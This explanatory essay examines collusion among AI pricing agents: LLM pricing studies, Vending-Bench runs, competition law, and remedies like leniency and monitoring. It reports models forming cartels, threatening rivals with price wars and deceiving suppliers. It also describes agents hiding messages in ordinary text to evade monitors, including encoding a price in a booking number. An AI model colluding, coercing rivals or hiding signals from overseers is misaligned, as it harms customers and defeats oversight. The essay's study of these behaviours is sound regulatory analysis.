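An A-corp would help most where the owner of a long-running agent is known but has little control over it. The agent's decisions would then put the company's money at risk, and other businesses could check those funds before dealing with the company. An A-corp would help less with an agent that has no owner, the case that prompted the Berkman Klein Center's proposal. Such an agent could not register, because an A-corp must have human owners, and it would be constrained only if other businesses refused to trade with anyone who lacked a valid key.

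## Enforcing the law against collusion among agents

Contracts, bonds and lasting identities help agents keep their promises, including promises to keep prices high. When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the agreed price floor in the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Inc. Russia, and Opus matched the cut the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it. The management would have been running a cartel if it had enforced the agreement, but it never acted on complaints.

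Competition law therefore has to make some promises harder to keep. It has more difficulty with sellers that keep prices high without promising anything.

### High prices without a message

Suppose sellers A and B buy drinks for $1.50 each and can charge either $2.50 or $2.10. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table shows daily profits in dollars, with A's first.

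| | B charges $2.50 | B charges $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $2.50** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A charges $2.10** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

On any single day, each seller earns more by charging $2.10, whatever the other does. But if B matches A's cut a day later, A gains $10 on the first day and loses $20 each day both prices stay low, so a single day of matching makes the cut unprofitable. If each seller expects the other to match, both can keep charging $2.50 without communicating, and customers together pay $40 a day more.

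Fast repricing makes collusion easier to sustain. If customers arrive evenly around the clock and B matches A's price cut within an hour, A gains only about 42 cents before it starts losing money.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each choice will earn. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, and to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices and then gradually raising them again. But Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, so economists questioned whether real firms would use such programs.

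*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pricing agents that ran on GPT-4, a language model that comes already trained. Two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer. In the main market, each unit cost the firms 1. The demand formula implies that competing firms would charge about 1.47 and earn 22 each per period. If one company owned both firms, it would charge about 1.92 and earn 34 from each.

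The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first then repeated that goal, while the second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher prices, and profits close to the monopoly level. A lawyer who checked the first set for signs of collusion would have found none.

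To find out why the agents set high prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from early periods and replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid a price war. The agent then charged substantially more, so concern about price wars can raise prices. That concern is probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war by name. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods.

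The main results come from an old model, but Fish and colleagues report that they also hold with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models also divided up markets when they chose quantities instead of prices. The *Institutional AI* experiment adapted its market from that paper.

### Collusion or poor learning

High prices do not prove that agents are deterring each other from undercutting. In *Collusion by Mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov argue that Q-learning programs can settle on high prices because they have not explored enough. Seller A might try $2.10 on a day when B also charges $2.10, earn $30, and learn to avoid low prices. It would then stay at $2.50 even if B would never have matched a cut. In the paper's experiments, programs that explored more thoroughly competed harder.

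The two explanations call for different remedies. Better software may correct a mistake, and a smarter rival can exploit it by cutting its own price. Neither would help if sellers correctly expected retaliation.

Fish and colleagues' experiment with the agents' notes suggests that expected retaliation contributes to high prices. But some of their agents charged more than the monopoly price, which even a perfectly organised cartel would avoid because it lowers profits. At least some of the overpricing was therefore a mistake, though customers pay too much whatever the cause.

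### Cartels in the vending tests

Some of the vending agents openly proposed price-fixing in their emails. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The arena games use the same competitive set-up as the simulation with Sol.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 runs of other business simulations | Formed cartels in 4 |
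| Claude Fable 5 | 12 runs of other business simulations | Formed cartels in 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 arena games | Proposed or joined cartels in all 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | 4 arena games against each other | No collusion |

Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 tried to control its rivals' prices by selling them discounted stock only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and by threatening a price war if they refused.

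The newest models behaved differently. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without a cartel, so doing well did not require collusion. All three models still deceived suppliers.

These tests are too small to rank the models reliably. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap of 9 to 4 or wider would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The models also faced different opponents, and a model cannot form a cartel with rivals that refuse. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude in its five arena games. Inc. Russia reports that the models in the July test knew they were in a simulation. The instructions may also have encouraged ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes instructions that included a threat to shut down less profitable agents.

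Andon Labs noticed that Fable 5 colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud. The company speculates that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect more than acts that do serious harm. If that is right, punishing agents for emails about prices might lead them to match prices without communicating.

### What competition law forbids

Real companies that exchanged emails like these would be easy to prosecute. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits anticompetitive agreements and other concerted action. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing.

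Firms that merely watch each other's public prices and set the same price usually break neither law. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough to sustain a claim of conspiracy. The EU's Court of Justice held similarly in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. Courts are cautious because firms that are competing also match each other's price cuts. In the drinks example, if B cuts its price, A earns $30 by matching it and nothing otherwise, so a court could hardly order A to ignore B's price.

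The agents in Fish and colleagues' study fall into this gap because they saw only past prices and their own results. Their principals had not agreed to anything, and the agents had not agreed in any ordinary sense.

Even when an agreement is explicit, a court may have to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system had messaged the Lithuanian travel agencies that used it about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the collusion unless they had distanced themselves from it. If only an AI agent had read the message, a court would have to decide whether the agency knew. American prosecutors have signalled that they will not accept ignorance as an excuse. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official responsible for criminal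 antitrust enforcement, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### RealPage and the state laws

Competitors can also coordinate through a supplier they share. In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them.

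In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement, which needed a judge's approval. RealPage would stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, and could train its models on their confidential data only if it was at least a year old. It would also accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms restrict what data the software uses, which is easier to check than whether a rent is too high. They would not affect an agent that uses only public prices.

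Sharing a supplier is not illegal in itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The court found that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels, and the plaintiffs did not argue on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other. By the same reasoning, two retailers would not break the Sherman Act just by using the same language model.

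California and New York passed stricter rules in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because claimants no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

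New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly uses such recommendations to set rents counts as a party to an illegal agreement, even if it never contacted another landlord. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that the law violated freedom of speech.

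California's definition could cover two sellers that use the same language model and give it each other's prices, but a claimant would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion. New York's law goes further by inferring an agreement from use of the software, but it applies only to landlords. Neither law clearly covers sellers whose separate agents watch public prices.

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law instead prohibit pricing programs that reward high prices and punish price cuts. Under his proposal, an authority could test a program by feeding it different market conditions. In the drinks example, the authority could show A's agent a rival that charges $2.50. An agent that considered only that day's profit would cut its price to $2.10. One that stayed at $2.50 might be colluding or might be bad at pricing, so the authority would also have to test how it responded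 when the rival cut its price.

### Adapting human remedies to agents

Authorities have tools besides prohibition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts them into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents. Each version works only if the agents meet certain conditions.

| Human tool | Version for AI agents | What must be true |
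|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards in training, loss of tools, exclusion | The agent, or whoever controls it, changes its behaviour in response and cannot return under a new name |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first agent to report | The agent recognises the collusion, can prove it and puts its own outcome first |
| Monitoring | Logs, statistical tests, random audits | Collusion leaves traces that honest pricing does not |
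| Market design | Sealed bids, delayed data, a mix of models | The agents cannot get the missing information another way |
| Governance | Documentation, outside review, staged release, shutdown | The agent behaves in use as it did in tests, and people can still stop it |

Some evidence for sanctions comes from an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) with Q-learning agents that set prices for competing platforms. A penalty reduced an agent's reward whenever its price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. This worked because the researchers controlled the rewards the agents learned from, which a regulator can rarely do with a company's agent. And if the colluding sellers' own prices determine the average, the sellers can avoid the penalty by raising prices together.

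Monitoring for collusion is difficult when agents resemble each other. If the cost of drinks rises by 10 cents, two copies of the same model may both raise their prices by 10 cents on the same afternoon without coordinating. To identify collusion, an investigator has to know how competing agents would have behaved, and in new kinds of markets perhaps nobody knows. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary text, as language models have done in experiments that Idowu and colleagues cite.

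Market designers try to make collusion unprofitable before it starts. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others before they find out. The European Commission used a similar idea against container shipping companies, which had to stop announcing price increases they were not bound to make. Hiding current prices would be less effective in the vending market, where Opus 5 could tell from its own sales that something had changed.

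Agents may also be less likely to settle on the same high price if they use different models. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion. But Fish and colleagues found high prices even when firms used different pricing agents, so variety alone is not a reliable safeguard.

Governance of AI agents works through the people in charge of them. Some public buyers require bidders to certify that they set their bids independently, and a false certificate is easier to prosecute than the cartel itself. A company could sign the same certificate for its agent, but the certificate would mean little unless the company had checked the agent's messages and tested how it sets prices.

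### Leniency when the conspirators are copies

Under leniency programs, competition authorities offer immunity or a lower fine to a cartel member that confesses. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, avoiding a fine of about €1.2 billion.

The policy works by making cartel members distrust each other. Suppose A and B can each expect another $100 from their cartel. The authority has a 20% chance of discovering the cartel on its own and would fine each seller $300. If both stay silent, each expects $100 − 0.2 × $300 = $40. If one reports, the cartel ends before either earns any more, the informer pays nothing and the other pays $300. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and so avoiding the fine. The table shows expected payoffs in dollars, with A's first.

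| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 40, 40 | −300, 0 |
| **A reports** | 0, −300 | −150, −150 |

If A is sure that B will stay silent, A does better by staying silent too. But if A thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that B will report, A does better by reporting. The authority can make reporting A's better choice whatever B does by paying the first informer $50. A then earns $50 by reporting instead of $40 if B is silent, and loses an average of $125 instead of $300 if B reports.

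This reasoning assumes that A and B decide separately and that each cares only about its own result. Both assumptions may fail if A and B are copies of one model with similar instructions. If A expects B to make the same choice, it will compare $40 each for silence with −$125 each for reporting, and stay silent despite the reward. Copies that cared about their combined earnings would also stay silent, since one report would bring the pair $50 and cost it $300.

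To make such copies report, the authority would have to offer a reward of more than $380. But any reward above $300 exceeds the other copy's fine, so the pair could profit by forming cartels just to report them. Idowu and colleagues warn of a version of this in which agents take turns colluding and reporting.

Evidence is mixed on whether copies of a model betray each other. In the CT-Bench experiments without contracts, some models almost always kept their promises to copies of themselves, while others almost never did. In the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the agents ran on one model, some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. Neither case involved a reward for informing, so an authority would have to test leniency on the models it wanted to deter.

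An informer also needs evidence to report. An agent in an email cartel can hand over the emails, but an agent that only expects its rival to match a price cut has nothing similar to offer. It may not even represent its behavior as collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule proposed by Banerjee (2023) that avoids this problem by rewarding price cuts instead of confessions. The first seller to abandon a collusive price receives a guaranteed income if the others cut their prices to punish it.

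In the drinks example, a guarantee of $60 a day would let A cut its price to $2.10 without fearing retaliation. If B matched the cut, A would earn $30 from sales and receive $30 from the authority. B has the same incentive to cut first, so in theory prices fall at once and the authority pays nothing. But copies that cared about their combined income would still keep prices high, because they earn $100 a day together by colluding and would get $90 under the guarantee. The authority also has to recognise a collusive price and distinguish punishment from ordinary price matching.

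Leniency may work better if it is offered to the companies that deploy the agents rather than to the agents themselves. Rival companies have separate finances even if their agents are copies of the same model, so each gains by confessing first. The offer would also give companies a reason to read their agents' logs. A platform could use a different developer's model to look for collusion, since a copy of the sellers' agents might share their inclination to stay silent.

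Sol's complaint in the vending simulation suggests an easier way to get evidence of collusion. When an agent asks a platform to punish a rival for charging too little, it may be revealing a price agreement. The platform should investigate whether there is an agreement before it acts against the rival. But agents could also invent such complaints.

### Useful cooperation and harmful collusion

Agents that cooperate for good reasons can look like a cartel. Five agents that agree to limit their catch from a shared lake restrict supply, as a cartel does, and may raise the price of fish for a while. But without the limit, the lake might soon have no fish left. When A and B both charge $2.50, they don't preserve any resource; they gain $40 a day between them, and their customers lose the same amount.

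A regulator therefore has to ask what the restraint achieves and whom it harms. Agents that spread their requests to a busy server over the hour benefit themselves and other users, while agents that divide the server's customers among themselves benefit at the customers' expense. Some agreements do both. Fishing agents might need to limit their catch to 50 tons a month to preserve the stock, but agree on 30 to raise the price. The regulator would have to know how fast the stock recovers to tell that the extra 20-ton cut benefited only the sellers.

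The boundary is also unclear for companies that cooperate on safety. ProMarket warns that AI developers could violate Section 1 by sharing sensitive information and best practices in an alliance to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A rule that discouraged all contact between competitors would prevent some price-fixing, but would also stop them from warning each other about a dangerous agent.

Platforms can make collusion harder by limiting what agents may discuss. A form for coordinating server use might accept only a time and a number of requests, so that agents cannot openly propose prices. An agent could still hide a proposal in the number, for example by booking 215 requests to suggest a price of $2.15. The platform could round bookings to the nearest hundred, but then an agent that really needs 215 requests would get only 200.
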